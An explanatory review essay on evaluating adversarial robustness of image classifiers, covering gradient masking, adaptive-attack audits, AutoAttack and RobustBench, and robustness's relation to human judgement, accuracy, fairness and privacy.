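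Developers' own robustness scores have often been far too high. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a cycle, now more than a decade old, in which researchers propose a defence and others break it with an adaptive attack. Early in this cycle, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they tested.

### How gradient masking misleads an evaluator

Gradient masking, which hides adversarial examples from an attack without removing them, is a common cause of inflated scores. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner) describes several ways this happens.

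Some defences turn a smooth function into a staircase. *Thermometer encoding*, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of digits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 changes nothing, and raising it to 0.71 turns one more digit into a 1. The gradient is zero on every step, so an attack that follows the gradient makes no progress, even though moving enough pixels to a different step could change the model's answer. Athalye and colleagues used the real defence to compute the model's output but treated the staircase as a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough for an attack to follow.

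Randomness can also mislead an attacker. One defence randomly resizes each image and pads its edges before classifying it. A gradient calculated for one size and position is a poor guide to the next, so Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws. Other defences put the image through a long series of calculations, for example by using a generative model to clean it up. The gradient can then shrink to almost nothing or become enormous as it is calculated backwards through the series.

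Developers can mask gradients without meaning to. Many attacks try to raise the *cross-entropy loss*, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class y. The gradient of this loss is

$$-(1-p_y)\,\nabla z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla z_i$$

where zᵢ is the model's score for class i before it converts the scores to probabilities. If the correct class scores 200 more than every other class, the other probabilities are about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The usual single-precision arithmetic cannot represent a number that small, so the computer stores zero and the whole gradient disappears. Dividing every score by 100 would leave all the model's decisions unchanged and bring the gradient back. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. Its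 gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and projected gradient descent was ineffective until they rescaled the scores.

Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms that should make an evaluator suspicious:

- An attack that takes one step does better than an attack that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although a white-box attacker has more information.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
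- A larger perturbation budget does not raise the attack's success.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images, although it could replace the whole picture.

Each symptom is a sign that the attack is not working properly. Their absence is reassuring but does not rule out masking.

### The 2018 audit and the guidelines that followed

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The defences' designers had argued, without proof, that they withstood white-box attacks. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The team's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the threat models the designers had chosen.

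The designers of the random resizing defence considered a stronger attack over many more sizes and positions, but dismissed it as computationally "impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over random draws instead of trying every combination, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

Only Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a variant of it held up. The variant's designers had tested it with a strong attack themselves and reported only 16% accuracy, with perturbations limited to about half the usual size.

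Combining adversarial training with a weak defence did not necessarily help. "Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" reported 80% accuracy for thermometer encoding with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone. The original training used a fairly weak attack, so the network never learned to withstand a strong one.

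In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for testing defences, with a checklist of common mistakes. Besides a precise threat model and white-box access for the attacker, their main recommendations are:

- Design attacks for the particular defence. Researchers tuned the existing attacks against older defences, so they may fail against a new one for uninteresting reasons.
- Use several attacks that work in different ways, including some that do not need gradients.
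- Add more steps and more random starting points to check that the score has stopped falling.
- Plot accuracy against the perturbation budget, which makes gradient masking easier to notice.

A defence may still keep some things secret, as encryption does with its keys. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can replace the secret easily and that an attacker cannot work it out by querying the model. Fresh random numbers for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

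The guidelines state just as firmly that testing against an attacker who does not know about the defence has almost no value. Carlini and Wagner used such attackers in 2017 solely to show that some defences failed even against them. Other researchers then cited that work to justify using the same easy test, and the guidelines record the pair's regret at not having made their purpose clear.

### The 2020 audit

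By 2020, designers were testing nearly all new defences with adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. To see whether this had solved the problem, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose 13 defences from three leading conferences and got around all of them. They contacted the designers before publishing. The designers of 12 defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the others did not reply.

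The table gives some of the results from both audits. Most are for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Audit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 2018 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
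| *k*-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Diverse ensemble (budget 0.01) | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference, which blends in other images | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, which deletes and reconstructs pixels, with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 32% |
| Adversarially trained detectors | 2020 | 55% | 37% |

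Some of the original tests had stopped too early. The diverse ensemble is a group of networks trained to disagree about the wrong answers, and its designers had attacked it with ten small steps per image. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, to 10% with 250, and then to 7% when they ran the attack three times on each image. Switching to an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating that attack reduced it to zero.

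In other cases, the published results already contained a warning. The paper on the error-correcting codes defence reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. With that budget, an attacker can turn every pixel of every image the same mid-grey, so no classifier can do better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. The paper nevertheless presented the graph showing this result as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients. In fact, the software undid an exponential with a logarithm, which changes nothing mathematically but produced rounding errors that ruined the gradients.

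The paper on another defence reported over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change any 55 pixels. Earlier research had found that changing 25 pixels was enough to make people read a different digit. A forum could question either claim without running an attack.

The hardest case was a set of detectors, one per class, each adversarially trained to recognise genuine members of its class. Tramèr and colleagues thought the designers had done everything right and at first expected the defence to hold. But the attack the designers had used to test it maximised the wrong quantity. To fool the system, an attacker has to make one wrong detector score higher than all the others. The designers' attack could also increase the quantity it maximised by raising every detector's score equally, which leaves the answer unchanged. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class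 at a time, accuracy fell to 37%, from 55% in the designers' test.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so their success against all 13 is not an estimate of how many defences fail in general. They did report every defence they chose, and they do not claim that the underlying ideas are worthless. They built all the attacks from known techniques, but no single attack would have defeated all 13 defences, so they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

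### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. Even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines sometimes tested their defences badly, so Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to work without expert adjustment. It is a fixed set of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model.

The first attack is *Auto-PGD*, an improved version of projected gradient descent. In the original, the evaluator chooses the step size, and a bad choice can make a fragile model look robust. Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget to cross the permitted region quickly. At set intervals, if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far. AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD for 100 steps on the cross-entropy loss.

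Because a confident network can make the gradient of that loss vanish, the second attack runs Auto-PGD on a different quantity, the *difference of logits ratio*:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 200 and the next two classes score 190 and 100, the ratio is −10/100, or −0.1. Dividing every score by 100 gives −0.1/1, which is the same, so the size of the scores no longer matters. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this ratio and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

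The third attack, *FAB*, searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, instead of the highest loss within the budget. It uses gradients but can work on some models that mask them. The last, *Square Attack*, uses no gradients. It makes random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the model.

Croce and Hein chose attacks that work differently because any one of them can fail badly. The table shows the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 networks under each attack, at perturbation budgets of 8/255 or 0.031.

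| Defence | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Reported by designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Level-set control | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Replacement training loss | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
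| *k*-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |

The cross-entropy attack alone would have given the network with the replacement training loss a score of 89.5%, although its true robust accuracy is zero. FAB found no adversarial examples for the images that the *k*-winners-take-all network had classified correctly, while Square Attack found them for most of those images. The attack using the DLR loss was the most dependable, never falling more than 12 points behind the best of the four.

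Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 research papers. For 48 of the 49 networks that do not use randomness, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than their designers had reported, and the exception differed by 0.03 points. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. One digit classifier's robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. AutoAttack also lowered all nine results for randomised defences, seven of them by more than 10 points.

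The size of the errors varied widely. The ten CIFAR-10 networks with the best AutoAttack scores at 8/255 each lost at most 4.6 points from their reported scores. But the two with the highest *reported* scores, 68.7% and 66.9%, fell to 36.5% and 26.9%, well below Mądry and colleagues' network from 2017. This is to be expected when researchers test their own work in different ways. A network can top such a ranking either by being robust or by facing a weak attack, so a forum should be most suspicious of a robustness claim that is much better than everyone else's.

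One network, trained on handwritten digits so that its robustness could be proved, allows a check on AutoAttack itself. Its designers had proved it robust on 93.32% of the test images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the attack can have missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the images. Few networks have a proven robustness this close to their accuracy under attack, and those that do may be unusually easy to attack well. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible one.

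### RobustBench

AutoAttack made a public ranking practical. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set one up with fixed datasets and budgets. For ℓ∞ changes, the budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 4/255 on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 also has an ℓ2 ranking with a budget of 0.5. Separate rankings cover image damage that no attacker has chosen, such as fog and blur. Entrants must describe their method in a public paper and share the trained network, and the organisers run AutoAttack themselves.

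RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence because AutoAttack might overrate them:

- *Networks whose gradients are generally zero*, such as those that use thermometer encoding. Attacks without gradients are usually weaker, and the smooth approximations that Athalye and colleagues used have to be designed for each defence.
- *Networks that use randomness when classifying.* They can give different answers to the same image, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes, and the random gradients weaken standard attacks.
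- *Networks that solve an optimisation problem for each input*, for example to clean up the image. Computing gradients through that process is very difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that most defences of these kinds obstruct attacks without making the model much more robust. They accept that there are exceptions, such as randomised smoothing, which uses randomness but comes with a proof of robustness. They also admit that the restrictions may bias the ranking, and promise to lift them if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded defences. Until then, a good rank means a network did well among those AutoAttack can test properly.

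The organisers also invite outsiders to attack the ranked networks with adaptive attacks, and they publish the lowest accuracy anyone has achieved. AutoAttack gives a warning if Square Attack lowers a network's accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, since black-box attacks should not do better than white-box ones. The *k*-winners-take-all network triggered the warning. Its designers had reported 52.4% accuracy and AutoAttack had found 18.5%, but the organisers reduced it to 7.4% by running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of another network with the same defence to 0.16% by estimating each gradient from 20,000 random points around the image.

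### The records

Croce and colleagues publish a list of downloadable networks with RobustBench's software. For each year, the table gives the highest robust accuracy in the May 2026 version of that list, counting only networks from papers dated that year or earlier.

| Up to | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59.53% | 29.22% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 38.14% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 38.14% |
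| 2022 | 66.56% | 47.60% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 59.68% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 59.68% |

Most of this progress came from improving adversarial training with larger networks, newer architectures and more training images, many of them made by image generators. Ordinary networks score 0% on both tests. The leading networks still misclassify about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images and two-fifths of attacked ImageNet images, even though the ImageNet budget is half as large. Very small differences in score mean little. The top two ImageNet networks, for example, are 0.12 points apart, or six images out of 5,000.

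*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) mainly studies how much clean accuracy the ranked networks give up. It dates from July 2026, but the newest of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks it takes from the ℓ∞ ranking is from 2024. It reports a record of 75.28%, higher than the record in the table, for a network modified with the MeanSparse method. The downloadable list ranks the same network second, at 73.10%.

Somebody most likely found a better attack. The list gives the lowest accuracy under any known attack, not necessarily AutoAttack's result. For example, it shows the 2021 record as 66.56%, although AutoAttack alone gave 66.58%. Bunzel's 75.28% is an AutoAttack result.

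Other entries support the same conclusion. MeanSparse changes a network after training to make it more robust, and six networks on the list use it. Each scores between 0.3 and 2.1 points lower than an unmodified network with the same architecture and almost the same clean accuracy. Researchers would probably not have proposed the method if their own tests had shown that it made networks less robust, so those tests probably overrated it in all six cases. The best-supported CIFAR-10 record is therefore 73.71%, from a network without the modification.

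### What a standard test misses

Standardisation has made robustness claims much easier to compare. Before AutoAttack, a reader who saw 47% in one paper and 67% in another could not tell whether the second network was more robust or had faced a weaker attack. RobustBench's organisers now attack the networks they list in the same way, and anyone can download most of these networks and repeat the test. Exaggeration is also harder to excuse, because running AutoAttack takes only a few lines of code. A developer who reports only the results of a weaker attack should have to explain why.

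However, researchers can tune their defences to a known test, even without intending to. Suppose a team trains 50 versions of a network and publishes the one with the best AutoAttack score. Picking the highest score favours versions that are more robust, but also versions on which AutoAttack happens to work slightly less well. Croce and colleagues asked for outside attacks with this danger in mind. The MeanSparse results show that such attacks are still needed, although they lowered the record by only about two points, whereas some defences lost 30 or 40 points in 2020.

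The same thing can happen to attacks. Researchers used to test new attacks mainly on two well-known networks, one of them from Mądry and colleagues. In a separate ranking of attacks on that network, the top two differed by only 0.03 points, so a new attack could take first place there without being better in general.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews nine sources on robustness testing and disputes the assumption that a fixed set of attacks is reliable. It cites MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Every model did worse than random guessing when judged only by its worst result. The review also notes that new kinds of attack can reverse a ranking.

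Talluri presents this as a direct contradiction of Croce and Hein, but the two studies measure different things. AutoAttack estimates accuracy within one stated budget, and that estimate can be correct even if the model fails under a different kind of change. The 2023 benchmark does show that a RobustBench rank does not measure robustness in general. Croce and colleagues themselves warn that a good rank does not guarantee that a model is safe to use.

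Other evidence in the review bears more directly on AutoAttack. Guo and colleagues designed an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Their attack corrects for cases where one part of the loss dominates the gradient and sends the attack in a poor direction. Li and colleagues found that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings. Kassis and colleagues tested defences that clean images with a diffusion model. The apparent robustness of these defences collapsed once the attacker calculated the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly. RobustBench would have excluded these defences, but a company using one could still publish an impressive score of its own.

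### Automating the adaptive attacker

Adaptive attacks find weaknesses that fixed ones miss, but they take time and skill that few regulators or courts have in-house. Tramèr and colleagues read each defence's paper and source code, formed hypotheses about its weak points, and revised their attack after each attempt.

Talluri's software, Auto-ART, automates part of the work. It checks for signs of gradient masking before running attacks that need a lot of computation, then chooses among more than 50 attacks based on what has worked before. Talluri reports that 92% of its warnings about gradient masking were correct. This figure does not measure how many masked defences it misses, which matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a score. The software also selects from existing attacks, whereas Tramèr and colleagues often had to write a new loss function for the particular defence they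 were testing.

AI agents can attempt that step too. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and others in which agents based on language models tried to break published defences. The best agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of defences in their original research code. A stronger language model succeeded on 54% and 21%. Original code was harder because it depends on particular software libraries and versions.

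Even 13% is hard to reconcile with the view that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Tramèr and colleagues had fixed procedures in mind, whereas an agent that reads the code and revises its approach works much as they did. Agents have also improved a great deal since 2025, and one helped to build the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition, so the benchmark's figures probably understate what agents can now do.

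If adaptive attacks took little work, a forum would depend less on the developer's own tests, but it would still need the trained model and the code of the defence. Researchers who enter RobustBench hand over their models voluntarily, but a company might refuse unless someone could compel it.

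## Whether robustness brings human-like judgement, accuracy and fairness

A robustness score can be correct for its perturbation budget and still leave open whether the model judges images as people do, how often it is right on ordinary inputs, and whether it treats people equally. To find out, researchers have to measure several properties of the same models. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, did this for 326 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. They compared 11 adversarially trained models with the corresponding ordinary ones and found these averages:

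| Property | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Share of clean accuracy kept under attack | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Share kept on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged images | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Share kept on sketches, silhouettes and other unfamiliar styles | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Decisions that follow shape, not texture | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| Decisions that follow the object, not the background | 0.94 | 0.93 |
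| Balance between classes (1 would be perfect) | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Calibration error (mismatch between confidence and accuracy) | 0.0056 | 0.0068 |

The differences in clean accuracy, resistance to attack and reliance on shape are statistically clear. The drop in balance between classes is borderline, and the other differences could easily be due to chance.

The largest side effect of adversarial training, by far, is on how much models rely on shape. The test uses pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Ordinary models mostly label such a picture "elephant", while adversarially trained ones mostly label it "cat", as people tend to. This supports the view that robust models rely on features people recognise. But a model can rely more on outlines than textures and still sort pictures into categories quite differently from a person.

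### Pictures on which robust models disagree

Reznik and colleagues tested categories directly in November 2026. They took four of the more robust ImageNet classifiers (two convolutional networks and two transformers) and generated pictures on which two of the classifiers gave opposite answers. Then they asked people what the pictures showed.

To make each picture, the researchers assigned two models different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". The image generator BigGAN produced candidates, and an evolutionary search adjusted its inputs until one model classified the picture as a lion and the other as a race car, both with high confidence. Using the generator kept the pictures object-like. Earlier experiments had altered pixels directly, and when both models were robust, people often could not recognise anything in the results. The search needed only the models' outputs, so gradient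 masking could not have blocked it. The researchers made three pictures for each combination of six model pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, for a total of 1,008.

Sixty people each sorted 168 pictures into the two classes, and ten people judged each picture. People were fairly consistent, with a person's answer matching the majority view of the other nine viewers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four models matched people's answers 48.6%, 49.3%, 50.8% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance.

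Most of this apparently damning result follows from the design. If two models give opposite answers to a question with two options, every human answer matches exactly one of them, so their rates of agreement with people add up to 100%. Each of the four models was tested on the same number of pictures, so their average had to be 50%, however good or bad they were. Even two models that saw almost exactly as people do would average 50% on the rare pictures on which they disagreed.

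The design allows people to agree with one model more than the other. Reznik and colleagues ran simulations in which one of the models captured the typical person's preferences, and that model scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the pictures made to target it. No real model came close to this, and even in the most uneven pair, people sided with one model 57.9% of the time and the other 42.1%, which could be chance. So none of these four models has learned human categories, but the figures near 50% don't measure how far off they are.

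A second measure, which takes confidence into account, is less limited by this constraint, because both models in a pair can have higher confidence on the pictures where their answers match people's. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match, the convolutional networks scored 0.10 and 0.15. The transformers' scores were not clearly different from 0.

The better evidence comes from 17 other robust models from RobustBench. The researchers had not used these models to make the pictures, so the models could have agreed with people nearly all the time. On average, they matched a person's choice 67.3% of the time (range 60.7% to 73.2%), while two people looking at the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time. The difference of 14.0 points has a 95% confidence interval of 11.9 to 16.0, so disagreement among people cannot account for it. The models also agreed with one another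 only 67.2% of the time, so they do not seem to share a non-human set of categories.

Reznik and colleagues found no significant relation between the 17 models' accuracy under AutoAttack, which ranged from about 39% to 61%, and their agreement with people. With only 17 models, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be significant, so the study could have missed a modest one. Among the original four models, however, the least robust, ResNet-101, agreed with people more often than the most robust, Swin-L, on pictures designed to make other models disagree.

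The way these pictures were made makes them unusual, so 67.3% is not an estimate of how often robust models agree with people about ordinary photographs. The experiment also included no ordinary models, so it cannot show whether adversarial training brought these classifiers closer to human judgement. A 2020 study by Golan and others, which Reznik and colleagues cite, provides some evidence that it does. Using digits and CIFAR-10 images, Golan and others generated pictures on which robust and ordinary models disagreed, and people tended to agree with the robust models. Together, the two studies suggest that adversarial training brings a model closer to human judgement but leaves a large gap, which a higher robustness score may not close.

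Reznik and colleagues offer the plausible reason that adversarial training constrains a model's answers only within a small distance of natural images. It does not directly teach the model where to put the boundary between lions and race cars, which lies much further from those images.

### Changes that people notice and models ignore

Another mismatch can arise within the budget, because a limit on distance cannot guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. If a permitted change turns a 3 into a 5, a model that still answers "3" counts as robust but is wrong.

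In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made such changes to handwritten digits. Their program altered each image within an ℓ∞ limit, using as a guide the nearest training image of a different digit, after allowing for small rotations and shifts. One member of the team also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results. At a limit of 0.4 per pixel, at least 70% of the viewers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones.

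The team tested these images on a classifier that was certified robust at the same budget for 87% of test images. It gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automated images, but agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade images. The robustness proof was mathematically correct, but the classifier should have changed its label for many of these images.

An undefended network agreed with people on 51% of the automated images that had changed their minds, while Binary-ABS, a robust design with a reported robust accuracy of 60% at this budget, agreed with them on 8%. When the team trained a series of networks with different budgets, those trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often on such images.

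The difficulty is a general one. For a given image, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that makes people see a different class:

- If ε is smaller than ε*, the model may still fall for harmless changes that are larger than ε.
- If ε is larger than ε*, a model that is robust within the budget must misclassify the image that has changed class.

A developer could avoid both problems only with a distance measure under which every harmless change is smaller than every meaningful one. The usual measures don't meet this condition. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered copies of a goldfinch photograph, one with a pineapple in place of the bird and one with faint random noise, that are the same ℓ2 distance from the original. They also prove that finding a measure that meets the condition is as hard as solving the classification task itself, since one could then label any image by finding its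 nearest labelled neighbour.

For photographs, the problem is probably minor at today's budgets. A budget of 0.4 is 102 of the 255 brightness steps, whereas the usual budgets are 8 steps for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. The team used digits because no one had achieved robustness to such large changes on anything else. For photographs, they cite work in which changes of 32 steps could turn one CIFAR-10 class into another, and a case in which 16 steps made a cat look like a printed shower curtain. The problem would grow if developers managed to certify much larger budgets, so a forum should not assume that a certificate for a bigger budget is always better.

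### The price in clean accuracy

In the comparison by Hesse and colleagues, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 8 points. Bunzel set out to measure this drop for all 186 models in four RobustBench rankings. The result depends heavily on the baseline.

| Ranking | Robust models | Mean loss against the best ordinary model | Mean loss against the same architecture | Models with a direct match |
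|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 points | 4.0 points | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 points | 7.9 points | 41 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 points | 8.5 points | 30 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 points | 14.0 points | 10 |

Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model exaggerates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models often have newer designs and far more training data. Comparing models of the same architecture is fairer. For 94 of the robust models, however, Bunzel could find no published accuracy for an ordinary version and used a related architecture instead. The fourth column leaves out those 94, so it covers only 90 models.

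Even these matches are imperfect. Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from published sources rather than retraining the models. Some robust ImageNet models have a modified first stage that their ordinary counterparts lack. For the ordinary ImageNet models, Bunzel also chose the original training recipes rather than improved later ones, which probably understates the accuracy loss for robust models trained with newer methods. Individual losses range from 2.2 to 15.8 points among the directly matched networks in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ ranking. One robust ImageNet model is 0.39 points more accurate than its match, so Bunzel's description of the gap as "universally negative" is true of comparisons with the best ordinary model but not of all the other comparisons.

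These losses allow a break-even calculation like the one by Raff and colleagues. The 30 ImageNet models lose an average of 8.5 points on normal inputs and classify 46.7% of attacked ones correctly. If attacks again make up a share p of inputs and always fool the ordinary model, and all errors cost the same, the robust model breaks even when

$$8.5\,(1-p)=46.7\,p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx 15\%$$

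Few services face nearly that many attacks. But if an error under attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 1.8%.

The loss of accuracy may not be permanent. Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness conflict on an invented task, but their proof doesn't establish how much accuracy is lost on real photographs. According to Bunzel's yearly averages, the accuracy gap between robust ImageNet models and the best ordinary model of the time shrank from 25 points in 2019 to under 14 in 2024. In the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ ranking, MixedNUTS comes closest to the best ordinary model, trailing it by 4.3 points. It blends the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one. Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that a better definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy. That argument fits the digit experiments, in which the standard definition rewarded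 some wrong answers.

Hesse and colleagues found a positive correlation between clean accuracy and adversarial robustness across their 326 models. This is consistent with the 8-point loss because most of the models had no adversarial training, and other choices, such as pre-training without labels on large image collections, often raised both. A buyer comparing unrelated models may therefore find that the more accurate one is also somewhat more robust, but a developer who adversarially trains a given design should still expect to lose accuracy.

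### Some classes are safer than others

Robust accuracy is an average, so it can hide large differences between classes. According to *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026), Benz and colleagues found that a model's robust accuracy could differ by more than 30 points between classes. A perception system could therefore have a good overall score but very little robustness in recognising pedestrians.

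Shah and colleagues used the confidence of 22 RobustBench models in the correct answer to estimate how large an ℓ2 change each model could withstand in each class. "Cat" was the weakest class for 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and "automobile" was the strongest for ten. The models were trained in many different ways, so the pattern probably has more to do with the images than with any one training method.

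They also report that more robust models tend to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. Part of this may be because the gap grows when every class improves by the same factor. If one class can withstand a change of 0.2 and another 0.4, the gap is 0.2. Doubling both widens the gap to 0.4, although the weaker class is better protected and the ratio is unchanged. Hesse and colleagues provide stronger evidence of imbalance, because they compared robust models with ordinary counterparts on unaltered images and found a slight drop in class balance.

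*FERD* (2025) calls such gaps an inevitable result of raising overall robustness, yet also presents a method for reducing them. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) lists several other methods, most of which give the weaker classes more weight or a wider margin during training. Developers can therefore work towards even protection across classes, but a forum would need results for each class to see whether they had.

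### Fairness between men and women

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, used 45,222 American census records to study models that predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They withheld each person's recorded sex from the models and used it to check the results. They trained a logistic regression model and a small neural network in three ways: ordinarily, adversarially, and adversarially with an added penalty for treating men and women differently.

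The attacker could alter six numerical fields, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Each cell gives the logistic regression's result first and the neural network's second. The gaps are the men's rate minus the women's, in percentage points.

| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with fairness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy under attack | 64.1% / 62.8% | 71.9% / 74.2% | 67.3% / 71.1% |
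| Gap in predicted high earners, clean data | 19.0 / 18.6 | 18.5 / 18.3 | 9.1 / 10.0 |
| Same gap under attack | 23.9 / 24.2 | 19.2 / 18.9 | 9.2 / 9.6 |
| Gap in actual high earners correctly identified, clean data | 12.2 / 8.0 | 17.3 / 8.7 | −3.0 / −8.7 |

Attacks made the ordinary models treat men and women more unequally, and adversarial training prevented 86% to 89% of that increase. But it barely reduced the inequality that existed without an attack.

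The last row shows why one measure of fairness is not enough. Adversarial training slightly narrowed the gap between the shares of men and women that the logistic regression classified as high earners, but it widened the gap between the shares of high-earning men and women that the model recognised, from 12.2 to 17.3 percentage points. With the fairness penalty, the second gap reversed, and both models recognised high-earning women more often than high-earning men. These figures varied by four or five points between the three runs, so their exact size means little.

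Rivas and Frank prove that a model can show no inequality on the first measure and the greatest possible inequality on the second. Suppose that half the men and half the women earn high incomes, and that a model picks exactly the high-earning men and the low-earning women. It selects 50% of each group, so there is no inequality on the first measure, but it recognises all of the high-earning men and none of the high-earning women.

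This evidence comes from a single dataset, the attack was not designed to increase inequality, and nobody checked whether the altered records described plausible people. An older, broader comparison, *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Singh, Varshney and colleagues, 2021), tested four types of model on eight datasets about subjects such as mortgages, poverty, bank accounts and heart disease. No type did well on every measure. Gradient boosting and random forests, which combine many decision trees, generally withstood attacks best, but logistic regression gave the most faithful explanations.

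Singh and colleagues then reweighted the training data to reduce bias. This made the models substantially fairer but, with a few exceptions, less robust, sometimes markedly so. The researchers measured robustness on only 20 records per run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even so, a developer who made a model fairer might have to explain a lower robustness score.

### Clues about who was in the training data

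*Membership inference* means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on the records of patients with a particular disease, this can reveal that someone has the disease. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tried membership inference on models trained with six methods for robustness. All six made the models more vulnerable to it than ordinary training did.

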